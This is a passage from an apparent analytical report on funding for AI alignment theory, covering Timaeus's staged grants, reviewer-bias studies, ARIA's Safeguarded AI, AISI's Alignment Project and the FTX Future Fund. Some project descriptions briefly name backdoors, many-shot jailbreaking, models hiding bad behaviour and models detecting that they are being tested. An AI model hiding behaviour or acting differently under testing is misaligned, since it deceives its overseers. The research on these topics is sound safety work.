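If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with their own success rate unchanged, about 15% of them would have won, closing roughly 30% of the gap. If the winners had applied as rarely as the losers, the gap would shrink by about half. Differences in applying therefore account for roughly 30% to 50% of the gap, assuming that those who didn't apply were about as good as those who did.

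Results from other countries are mixed. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners of early grants in British medical research also went on to bring in more research income, but found no other difference in academic output across the whole sample. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that American biomedical researchers who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) received $290,000 less from the NIH on average over the next five years, but that the difference disappeared in the five years after that.

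### What carries over to a field with few funders

The Matthew effect could be stronger in alignment theory. A Dutch scientist who loses one competition can enter several others with different judges, while an alignment theorist has only a handful of funders to try, some of which share staff or advisors. Funders also notice one another's grants, so Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI could have helped MIRI raise money elsewhere despite the published criticism.

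Discouragement probably also matters more in alignment. The Dutch council runs regular competitions open to anyone qualified, whereas alignment funding depends more on a grantmaker's encouragement. A theorist who has had one rejection and no encouragement has little reason to spend weeks on another proposal, and outsiders would never know that the theorist had decided not to apply again.

The effect could also be weaker among funders of theoretical alignment work. Dutch reviewers compare many applicants and may use an earlier award as a shortcut. A funder considering a dozen theoretical programs can examine each one closely and change its mind, as Open Philanthropy did when it saw the review of logical induction.

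Grant sizes also make the comparison harder. In the Dutch data, narrow winners and narrow losers later received awards of about the same size, so the whole gap came from how often each group won. Alignment funders can also reward earlier success with much larger grants, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI, and Bol and colleagues' comparison shows no similar increase in grant size.

Nobody can currently repeat the Dutch comparison on alignment grants, because funders do not publish ranked lists of applicants that show the funding cutoff. Even if they did, there would be too few theorists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 10% against 26%, a researcher would need almost 90 applicants on each side of the cutoff, which is more than the total number of theoretical programs described here.

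The study shows a weakness in scoring track records. By January 2025 Timaeus had published papers partly because earlier donors had paid people to write them. If a scorer gives it credit for those papers and then finds that programs with papers get more money, the scorer has partly measured the effect of the earlier grants. Scorers can reduce this problem by rating founders as they stood before their first grant and recording earlier funding in a separate column. With this method, Timaeus's score for past results falls from 1 to 0, Murfet's standing stays at 2, and Christiano keeps his high scores because he earned them before ARC existed.

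## The ability to promise concrete milestones

When Timaeus first asked for money in mid-2023, it had no results of its own, and few donors could follow its theory. But it could offer a short and fairly cheap test of whether the theory was useful. According to the milestones explanation, funders respond to offers like this. The team has to promise specific results before it starts work, because nearly every team has something to show after six months, and a donor learns little if the team decides afterwards which results count.

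### The proposal of 2023

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying neural networks by watching their internal structure form during training. Vanessa Kosoy later called this one of the most interesting agendas in alignment. The team asked donors on Manifund to fund a six-month first phase to test whether the approach was viable. Timaeus later reported an initial budget of $145,000, almost exactly what Manifund's regrantors gave it.

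The team planned to finish analysing a toy network that other researchers had built to study how networks pack many concepts into few numbers. It would then examine induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern, and look for phase transitions in other networks whose structure researchers already understood. The team divided this work into papers, each to be submitted to a conference or journal.

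The DevInterp plan had dates and outputs that anyone could count. But the team expected to "confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program" and did not say what finding would make it give up. A paper can report success or failure, so the number of submissions would show only that the team had been working.

### The learning coefficient

Much of the first phase depended on measuring one number. Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner that uses Bayes's rule to weigh every possible setting of a network's weights. This learner favours regions with low free energy, which is approximately

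F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training samples, L is the loss at the best parameters in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises complexity.

The learning coefficient, λ, describes how much the weights can vary around their best values before the network gets noticeably worse. For example, a network might have a single weight w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the weights with a loss below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights with a loss below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is usually much lower, because many changes to the weights barely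 affect the output.

The formula also explains why the team was looking for phase transitions. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 10, and a more elaborate one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 50. With 10,000 samples, their free energies are about 5,192 and 5,461, which favors the simpler solution. With 100,000 samples, they are about 51,115 and 50,576, which favors the elaborate one. The phase transition between them occurs at around 43,000 samples.

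In 2023 it was unclear whether any of this would help with real networks. Engineers do not train them by Bayes's rule, and nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Timaeus and its collaborators estimate it by adding random noise to a trained network's weights, keeping them close to their trained values, and measuring how much the loss rises. A larger rise means a higher λ.

### What the first phase found

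In February 2024 Timaeus reported accurate estimates of λ in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks are much simpler than language models because their layers only multiply and add. Mathematicians can work out the exact λ for such networks, which makes them a good test of an estimator.

The findings on phase transitions were more mixed. The team found them in the toy network and also examined two small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), one with 3 million parameters trained on text and one with 50,000 trained on regression problems. Estimates of λ revealed changes that the loss alone did not show. But these changes were not always fast when measured in training steps, so the team began calling them developmental stages.

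Slow changes don't refute the theory, which doesn't predict how fast changes happen in training steps. But they weaken the team's original belief that phase transitions "dominate the training process". By February the team expected only that enough of the important structure would form in stages for the approach to be useful. When the team closed the grant on Manifund, it called the project "a major success". A donor who had hoped for sudden transitions everywhere might have disagreed, and the proposal included no criterion for settling the disagreement.

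It is also hard to say how much of this success the grant paid for. The regrantors' money arrived only in August 2023, and the team had mostly or entirely finished the first two papers on its list before Timaeus launched that October.

The February update contained a better milestone than the proposal did. Timaeus aimed to analyse GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by the end of 2024. By the middle of that year it had some experience with the smallest version, and in early 2025 it reported that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters. The team had feared that large models would need a prohibitive number of samples, but a few hundred often gave consistent estimates of λ. Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, and the team could not check the accuracy of these because there is no exact value of λ for a language model to compare them with.

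### Why a funder might pay in stages

Open Philanthropy's $1,557,000 for Timaeus came in January 2025, after most of these results. Together with the initial budget, it can illustrate the appeal of staged funding. Suppose the first stage has a 30% chance of success, an assumed figure, and the funder pays for the second stage only if the first succeeds. The expected outlay, in millions of dollars, is

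0.145 + 0.3 × 1.557 ≈ 0.61

A funder that committed both sums at the start would spend $1.70 million whatever happened. This funder and one that pays in stages both end up with a successful program 30% of the time, so paying in stages cuts the average cost per success from about $5.7 million to about $2.0 million.

Open Philanthropy did better than this because other funders paid for the first stage. In a mid-2024 proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus said it had raised $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, LTFF and AISTOF, another AI safety fund. The table of grants above omits at least $200,000 of that.

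But no funder seems to have planned the sequence. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) says the January grants were for operating expenses and that the research "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment", but it lists no milestones. Open Philanthropy may have agreed on milestones privately.

Staging saves money only if the first stage tests what the funder cares about. Suppose one program in ten would make AI safer, and 90% of those would pass the first stage. The value of the test then depends on how many of the other programs also pass. The table uses assumed rates of 20% for a rigorous test and 80% for an easy one, with the same two sums of money as before.

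| First stage | Programs that pass | Useful programs among those that pass | Average cost per useful program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, both sums committed at once | All | 10% | $17.0 million |
| Searching test | 27% | 33% | $6.3 million |
| Easy test | 81% | 11% | $15.6 million |

With the easy test, the funder saves very little and may become more confident than it should, since most of its programs have "succeeded".

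Timaeus's first stage seriously tested whether λ could be estimated in a large network. If nobody could do this, the program would have had little left to offer. But the estimates could work and still do nothing for safety. Timaeus acknowledged this in February 2024, when it wrote that its basic science should be judged by its contribution to alignment.

Funding in stages has a drawback for researchers too. At that point Timaeus had money only until October and was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety. It warned that it would eventually lose excellent researchers this way. If a funder waits for proof, the people who could have supplied it may take other jobs first.

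### The dated plan and what became of it

The mid-2024 proposal is the best test of milestones in Timaeus's history, because it promised specific papers by specific conference deadlines. Timaeus asked for $670,000 over eight months: $100,000 for partly funded projects, $410,000 for unfunded ones, and $160,000 for more assistants and computing to speed up the work. It applied the learning coefficient to safety problems such as backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

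It received $80,680, or 12% of what it asked for. In August 2026 Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, reported what had happened to the four main projects.

| Project | Planned submission | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to copy | January or February 2025 | Not done, though a later paper studied related questions |
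| Whether a preference for simple solutions makes models hide bad behaviour | May 2025 | A position paper, then applied work that led to a paper at a 2026 conference |
| Detecting backdoors | May 2025 | No detector, though other researchers built one using a closely related method |
| A safety test based on a model's internals | September 2025 | Became a different project, which Timaeus did not publish |

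Timaeus completed none of the four projects as described. It had only an eighth of the money and could hardly have done them all, and Hoogland also cited priorities that changed during the research. He did not report on a fifth project in the timetable, which would have measured how easily further training undoes a model's safety training.

Timaeus skipped to the last project in the table because new research had opened up better possibilities. It worked with AISI on telling whether a model had done well on a test by memorising the answers or by learning something general, and expected to finish by the end of March 2025. By the time of the final report, other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, which made the work less valuable to publish. In a second project with AISI, Timaeus studied how far a model can be compressed, which matters for security because a smaller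 file is easier to steal. It promised this project by April 2025, and a paper on compression and the learning coefficient appeared in October.

The team therefore did well on its targets for measuring λ and badly on its targets for using λ to make AI safer. This would fit with the earlier milestones being easier, but the safety targets also had less money. The team also kept producing research. Developmental Interpretability, the research community's website, lists three papers from January 2026, including one that adapts the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

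The milestones explanation fits this sequence poorly. The 2023 proposal raised nearly its whole budget without a failure condition, while the proposal with the clearest dates raised an eighth of its target. Open Philanthropy then gave more than twice that target for operating expenses. Manifund's regrantors usually make small grants, so $670,000 was always going to be hard to raise there. Even so, AISI, Coefficient Giving and SFF funded Timaeus after it missed the dates.

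Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, who donated to the mid-2024 proposal, was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had built a team and produced research. He did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge its prospects, and he was somewhat sceptical because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little. If this one turned out to be a dead end, he expected the team to notice and move on. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked in his organisation's shared office. Gleave was funding the team's willingness to change its plans, and holding it to a strict milestone would have penalised it for doing so.

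Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution also depends little on research milestones, since even the conditional part is tied to hiring and computing needs. Resolution's own plan is staged. It wants to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if it can first show "successful exploration of many parallel research investigations", but an outsider would struggle to tell when it had done so. Its founders wrote that no theoretical alignment non-profit had yet affected how deep learning works in the most advanced systems. In 2023 the Timaeus team expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

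### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, who researches natural abstractions, thinks funders' interest in visible progress has damaged the whole field. He starts *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, whether or not solving them would help people survive advanced AI.

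His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is making progress on something, even though it is hard to measure whether his work reduces the danger.

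Wentworth adds that newcomers often flinch from the hard part of a problem and then find reasons to work on an easier one. He blames this partly on recruitment, which he thinks brings in too many ordinary science undergraduates and too few people with the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He says people with that knowledge tend to see ways to approach the hard problems.

The post's reviewers disagreed about it. One argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, since researchers should prefer problems they can solve. This reviewer also pointed out that the field, including agent foundations, was growing every year, and cited a comment by Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor while a few people still do good work. Another reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but thought that researchers with good taste could help by following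 their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and he offers no count of grants. MIRI's funding fits his model poorly. MIRI kept many of its results private from 2017, yet in 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it nearly three times its previous award. A funder that paid only for visible progress would not have made that grant. But donors who had known MIRI for years could rely on other impressions of it, which they would not have of a newcomer like Alice. The selection model may therefore explain first grants better than renewals.

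Timaeus doesn't fit neatly on either side of the argument. Deep linear networks are about as easy to study as neural networks get, and the team's first milestones concerned what it could measure in them. Yet Timaeus names Wentworth among the researchers who endorsed its work. Starting with an easy problem may be harmless if the team uses it to check a tool that it needs later, but it may do harm if the team never moves on. To guard against that, a funder could ask at the start which later problem the first result would help solve.

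Funders could also reward Alice for learning why an approach was failing, since a clear account of that would save other people months. If researchers could promise either a method or a documented reason to abandon it as a milestone, they would not need to find an easier problem to stay employed.

### Payment in arrears

AISI's Challenge Fund ties money to milestones much more tightly than any grant to Timaeus appears to have. According to AISI's *Grants*, the fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. It pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers submit a report based on milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances. Researchers also attend regular progress meetings and report on their spending. ARIA, the other British funder, divides its main program into phases.

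Paying in arrears protects the public from funding work that never happens, but it favours applicants who already have money. A team awarded £200,000 for a year would have to find about £17,000 for salaries and computing before the first payment arrived. A university could easily cover this, but a new non-profit might not be able to. The fund also accepts only academic institutions and non-profits, so an independent theorist would need one of them as a host.

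Monthly reports suit experimenters, who can report that a model has finished training, better than theorists, who may spend the month on two proofs that both fail. Theoretical work can also take years. Einstein took about ten to get from his first thoughts on the subject to special relativity. Theorists would lose little if AISI accepted a careful description of a failed attempt as a milestone. But the fund is mainly for research on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI, so it offers little evidence about how milestones affect theoretical programs.

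### Theorems with deadlines

To separate the effect of milestones from the effect of closeness to deep learning, we could compare agent foundations proposals that promise a specific theorem by a specific date with those that don't. If the first group did better with funders, milestones would matter in their own right. None of the agent foundations grants in the earlier table has a published purpose that promises a specific theorem by a specific date.

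These grants show that funders will sometimes pay for theory that is far from deep learning and has no published milestones, but not whether milestones would have brought in more money.

Theorists have good reasons not to promise theorems. Timaeus could set a date for an experiment because it knew it could report the result either way. A mathematician doesn't know how long a proof will take, or even whether the statement is true. A deadline would encourage theorists to promise results they had nearly proved already, and the funder would then be paying for the least uncertain part of the research. MIRI had not publicly promised logical induction, the result behind its larger grant in 2017.

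A theorem would also be an odd milestone, because its validity is easier to check than its relevance, which is what a safety funder most needs to know. A commenter on *Alignment is almost exactly opposite of abstract math?* argues that readers can follow a proof and be sure it is valid, but that it is much harder to tell whether the mathematics has anything to do with reality. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had the same difficulty in 2016, when they admired MIRI's work on self-verifying software but doubted that it would help.

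A funder could ask for a second milestone on relevance, for example that a theory of agents should predict something about a language model within a year. But only theorists already working close to deep learning can promise that, because tests of relevance need existing AI systems and the most capable ones are neural networks. A funder that insists on such tests will end up favouring theory about neural networks, even if it has no preference for the subject.

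## The technical background of grantmakers

Two careful readers can agree that a theorem is valid but disagree about whether it matters for AI safety, perhaps because they trained in different subjects. If so, a program's chances of funding depend partly on who reads its proposal. The two versions of this explanation make different predictions about what happens when a funder hires a specialist.

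### Judging a field and favouring it

In the competence version of this explanation, grantmakers fund what they can evaluate. A grantmaker who doesn't know a field well enough to tell good proposals from bad ones will either reject them all or rely on someone else's judgement. Open Philanthropy relied on outside judgement in 2017, when one external review helped MIRI get a much larger grant. It came close to rejecting a field in 2025, when it warned that its staff might lack the expertise to assess research on agency.

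In the resemblance version of this explanation, grantmakers fund projects that resemble their own past work. They may overrate the problems they spent years on, or want their old field to grow.

Suppose a funder with no expertise in learning theory hires a learning theorist, and half of the learning theory proposals it receives are strong. The approval rates below are invented.

| Who reads the proposals | Strong proposals funded | Weak proposals funded | All proposals funded |
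|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| A specialist who only judges better | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| A specialist who only favours the field | 45% | 35% | 40% |

If competence is all that matters, the funder makes better choices but needn't fund any more learning theory than before. If resemblance is all that matters, weak proposals benefit as much as strong ones. Resemblance would increase total funding for the field, but competence could too, since a funder that used to refuse the whole field because nobody could assess it would start making grants once it hired a competent specialist. A list of grants therefore can't distinguish the two explanations without some measure of how good the proposals were, including the rejected ones.

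The versions also differ on how much outside advice should matter. If staff lack the competence to judge a program, a funder can overcome this by asking an expert. If staff simply prefer their own kind of research, the expert's opinion should make much less difference.

### Experts judging their own field

Nobody has measured the quality of rejected alignment proposals, but economists have studied the same problem in medical research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) examined the panels that review applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work.

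Researchers whom reviewers cite are probably better than those they don't cite. Li got around this problem by using the fact that each panel has both permanent and temporary members. She compared applicants cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Her appendix shows, for example, that applicants cited by two reviewers had a similar spread of quality whether the reviewers were both permanent, both temporary, or one of each. If permanent members have more influence and the applicants they have cited do better, the applicants' quality is unlikely to be the reason.

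To test whether close reviewers also judge better, Li measured quality by the citations that the research later received, which the panels couldn't have seen. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that the panels' decisions tracked later citations more closely when reviewers worked in a related field and had cited the applicant.

So both versions were right about the NIH, where reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area and also more biased in favour of them. Li found that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, a slightly more cautious wording than "tend to dominate" in the 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*. A funder that replaced its specialists with impartial outsiders might therefore choose worse projects.

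*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a different result. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as evaluators, some who worked on the disease and some who had no connection with it. Each evaluator scored a randomly chosen batch of 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

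Boudreau and colleagues measured how close an evaluator's work was to a proposal by comparing the keywords on the evaluator's papers with standard medical keywords that a librarian had assigned to the proposal. The closest evaluators gave lower scores than the most distant ones, by about 0.9 points in the strictest analysis. Scores typically varied by 2.6 points around the average, so this is a moderate effect, but it could easily reorder a competition. In a simulation that used only the closest evaluators' scores, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average.

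Boudreau and colleagues think experts are harsher because they notice more flaws. It may take a specialist to see why a proposed experiment won't work, while anyone can see why a cure would be valuable. They also found that evaluators penalised unusual ideas, which they identified by pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel proposals, a bit more novelty helped. This finding is less secure, because researchers can't assign novelty at random and very novel proposals may be worse on average.

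The resemblance version finds little support in this experiment, most likely because reviewers didn't know whose applications they were reading. NIH reviewers did know, and Li measured closeness by whether they had cited the applicant. Boudreau and colleagues make a related point about earlier NIH evidence, which also came from committees whose members discussed the applications together. Reviewers who seem to favor their own subject may often be favoring people they already know or respect. In alignment, that preference would be hard to separate from the influence of track record, because grantmakers nearly always know who is applying and often talk with applicants at length first.

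The experiment also makes it less obvious that agent foundations would get better reviews from researchers in the field, who might find more flaws in the proofs than an outsider would. However, Christiano, the advisor most familiar with MIRI's subject in 2016, was also the most optimistic, though he knew whose papers he was reading.

Researchers' expectations of bias can shape a field before any applications are reviewed. In an interview with Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks why researchers would put much effort into an application if they expect the panel to be against their field. If theorists choose funders based on who works there, each funder's grants will resemble its staff's interests even if the staff judge applications fairly.

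### Category theory at ARIA

The two British public funders are good case studies because people with strong technical views ran their programs. David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, is a software engineer and co-inventor of the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable.

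His plan was to have AI systems prove that their work is safe. People write a mathematical model of a system, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI system then designs a controller and supplies a proof that the controller meets the specification. A simple, trusted program can check the proof.

One kind of certificate is a danger score. Suppose every possible state of the grid gets a score of zero or more, and every blackout state scores at least 1. If the score never rises on average from one moment to the next, and the grid starts with a score of 0.01, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most 1%. Finding such a score may be very hard, but a neural network can search for one. Checking the score is easier and doesn't require trusting the network that found it. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid.

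This requires languages that can describe many kinds of systems precisely. Dalrymple looked for them in category theory, which studies how mathematical structures relate and combine, and in formal semantics, which gives the expressions of a language exact mathematical meanings. ARIA lists 22 funded projects in the theory part of the program. Six titles include "category," "categorical" or a close variant, and three more name tools from category theory. Only one title mentions neural networks, and one other mentions machine learning.

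The explanation based on closeness to deep learning fits this list poorly. Neural networks appear in the program mostly as components whose behaviour has to be bounded, and the mathematics would be much the same if the components were built another way. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the program's revised thesis, Ammann writes that representing a neural network is more a practical problem than a theoretical one, because the network is just another continuous function.

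One of the 22 projects is Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". Her agenda is a theory of agents, close to what Open Philanthropy said it might not be able to judge. At ARIA she was applying to people who could follow at least some of the mathematics, so her grant fits the competence version. But ARIA may have funded her because its program needed her work, rather than out of any general sympathy for agent foundations. It wanted its languages to handle Knightian uncertainty, which can't sensibly be expressed as a single probability, and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is designed to do that.

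### ARIA drops its machine-learning award

ARIA had also intended to give £18 million, about 30% of the program's budget, to a non-profit that would develop the machine-learning part of the plan. It had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models of the previous year had all been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the needed abilities anyway, so a dedicated team would add much less. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop. Dalrymple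 agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. The stated reason holds up fairly well, though someone who believed the resemblance version could say that an enthusiast for formal mathematics had found a reason to move money there from machine learning. The models' progress was public, and other people had measured it. Dalrymple was also giving up part of his own plan, which had included the machine-learning award from the beginning.

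ARIA's next cut makes simple favouritism even less likely. It also dropped the second round of its funding for applications, such as energy networks and clinical trials, and shifted the focus to cybersecurity, which a director who just wanted more category theory would have had little reason to do. By May 2026 it had allocated all the money for tools and theory, and new applicants could get funding only for applications. The current call, according to ARIA, is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and an outside group tries to break what they build.

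Closeness to deep learning doesn't explain the change either. Rapid progress in deep learning should have made a funder keener on machine-learning research, but it made ARIA less keen. The change depended on whether someone else would do the work without ARIA's money. None of the six explanations covers that, although it could affect any funder that thinks about what its grants add.

By Dalrymple's account, only three other people had any part in the decision, and nobody consulted a review panel. At a funder organised like this, the director's background can influence decisions more than it could if a large committee made them.

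Dalrymple has since become the program's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who founded PIBBSS, has replaced him as director. If a director's background drives the grants, a new director should change the program. So far the mathematics has barely changed. ARIA kept the same contracts, funding and objectives for the tools, and Ammann still relies on category theory as the common foundation. The program has moved towards applications, but that shift began under Dalrymple.

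This is a weak test, because Ammann had worked on the program since before its launch and, by ARIA's account, had effectively been running it alongside him. An outsider with a background in, say, interpretability would have provided a stronger test.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project invited proposals in many more subjects, from computational complexity to interpretability. According to the introduction to the project's list of research areas, AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrates. Looking for such gaps would push AISI away from whatever Open Philanthropy already funded.

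The list still reflected its writers' backgrounds. AISI admitted that some areas had far more detail than others because its own teams or collaborators had worked on them, and gave debate as the example. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, had proposed debate as a safety method in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei. AISI said applicants shouldn't take more detail as a sign of importance. But a detailed list of open problems makes it much easier to write a good proposal, so debate researchers had an advantage even if no reviewer favoured them.

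AISI also had a practical reason to prefer familiar subjects. Its scientists mentor the researchers it funds, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and they would be much less useful to a project they couldn't follow.

The selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which AISI scored on five criteria. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists the criteria, which include clear objectives, tangible outputs and the team's track record, so two of the rival explanations were among AISI's published criteria. None of the five requires a link to neural networks. Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment, and each funder could score proposals by its own criteria.

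AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and funded 60. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and 59% of those were funded. Roughly 94% of all rejections happened at the first stage, for which the published timetable allowed one week. If reviewers' backgrounds affected the outcome, they probably did so mostly in that week, when people sorted hundreds of short documents from dozens of disciplines. AISI hasn't said who those people were.

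The best check would be to count how many of the 60 awards went to projects with no direct link to neural networks. Descriptions of six of the awards give some idea of the range.

| Project | Main field | Link to neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, on rules and incentives for AI systems | Economics | None directly |
| Ben Van Roy, on how training can produce a misaligned system | Mathematical modelling | Indirect, through a general model of training |
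| John Duchi and colleagues, on the data needed to learn people's real preferences | Statistics | Indirect |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, on making the outcome of training more predictable | Physics | Direct |
| LawZero, on an AI system that is safe by design | Machine learning | Direct |
| Three researchers in Tübingen, on whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Machine learning | Direct |

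The economists' work is the clearest example of theory that is far from deep learning. Among other things, they study what an AI system should remember and forget, which designers can choose for software but not for people. The answer might apply to almost any kind of AI system. Silverstein and Ganguli's work is much closer to deep learning. They are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, and they plan to run it on transformers.

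Six of 60 projects are too few to give a reliable proportion, especially since AISI picked three of them to show the variety of its projects. Still, AISI was clearly willing to fund theory without a direct link to neural networks, and its Canadian partners seem to have been too. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports four more projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, each funded at up to $165,000 a year.

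UK AISI's list of seven advisors fits the competence version reasonably well. It includes two theoretical computer scientists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, who both praise the project for seeking provable guarantees. Others come from machine learning and cognitive science. None is an economist, so AISI must have either found the expertise to judge Bergemann and Morris's proposal elsewhere, perhaps among its outside reviewers, or trusted the reputations of these two eminent economists.

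Another advisor, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won an award. The advisors' stated role was to guide the project's direction, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so the award isn't evidence that Bengio had any say in it. Still, it illustrates how hard it is to separate expertise from acquaintance in a small field, where the people best able to advise on a subject often have projects in it.

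When AISI announced the project's awards in February 2026, it said the next round would open that summer. It later said that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. In the same year, Irving and two colleagues left for Resolution. The competence version of this explanation predicts that a funder will find it harder to keep funding a kind of research after losing the people who can judge it. But AISI has given no reason for the change. Its partners may have had no more money to offer, and the 60 projects already needed supervision.

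### Staff who already agree

Even a perfect match between a grantmaker's background and a funder's grants could arise because the funder hired someone who shared its preferences. ARIA could have hired someone else if it had preferred interpretability, and it presumably picked Dalrymple at least partly because it liked his plan. If so, ARIA's preferences explain both the choice of director and the grants, and the director's training adds nothing to the explanation.

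Hiring can also continue the pattern. Ammann was already part of the program when she took it over, so ARIA's choice of a successor kept its direction stable. That stability is consistent with the director's background making no difference, but also with it mattering so much that ARIA took care to find a similar director.

The medical studies largely avoid this problem. Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random, and Li compared applicants who differed only in which panel members had happened to cite them. The closest equivalent in alignment would be a grantmaker leaving for reasons unrelated to research, such as a long illness, and a colleague with different training taking over the same proposals. Irving's departure doesn't qualify, since he left to do alignment research on a larger scale.

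Funders' mandates also matter. ARIA is supposed to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it, and AISI looked for neglected areas. Even if their staff had exactly the same training as Open Philanthropy's, both would have had good reason to fund mathematics that Open Philanthropy was leaving alone. The British awards therefore show that some funders will pay for theory far from deep learning, but they are weaker evidence about why.

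The funders also had different applicants. ARIA's theory call asked for mathematical languages and formal semantics, so it probably drew few proposals about the internals of language models. Sixteen of its 22 theory projects went to university teams, in subjects that had existed for decades before anyone connected them with AI safety. Most of the alignment programs in this report are run by small non-profits or independent researchers. AISI's applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and many of them had probably never considered applying to Open Philanthropy.

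The groups of applicants overlap a little. Surya Ganguli, who won AISI's support for the work on training methods, had earlier received an interpretability grant from Open Philanthropy, part of the $15.7 million it spent on university projects about deep learning. Both of his projects concern neural networks, so his grants can't show whether the two funders differ in their taste for abstract theory. Kosoy's case could be more useful if she has ever asked Open Philanthropy to fund the mathematics that ARIA funded. If it turned her down, the reviewers' comments might show whether they thought the work was irrelevant or couldn't judge its relevance.

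## The 2022 funding surge and the FTX collapse

A funder may turn down a theorist because the idea looks weak, because nobody on the staff can follow it, or because there is no money left. According to the timing explanation, a program's first funding depends on when its researchers applied, regardless of the program's content. If so, a group working on agent foundations in the spring of 2022 should have found money more easily than an equally good group that started studying neural networks a year later.

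### What the Future Fund paid for

Much of the new money in 2022 came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX. His foundation launched the Future Fund at the end of February. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) gave the staff's plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and said they could in principle distribute $1 billion. By June they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund had given $32 million to AI safety by August, about 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on it in all of 2023.

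Theory got a small part of this. The clearest case is $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. That grant and the $1.25 million for ARC total $2.75 million, less than a tenth of the $32 million. Many of the other AI grants the staff described in June were much closer to deep learning, including $5 million for a research assistant built on a language model and up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning. The fund's biggest grants went to other causes or to other grantmakers, such as $15 million to Longview, which advises philanthropists, and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, as Fortune (2022) reported.

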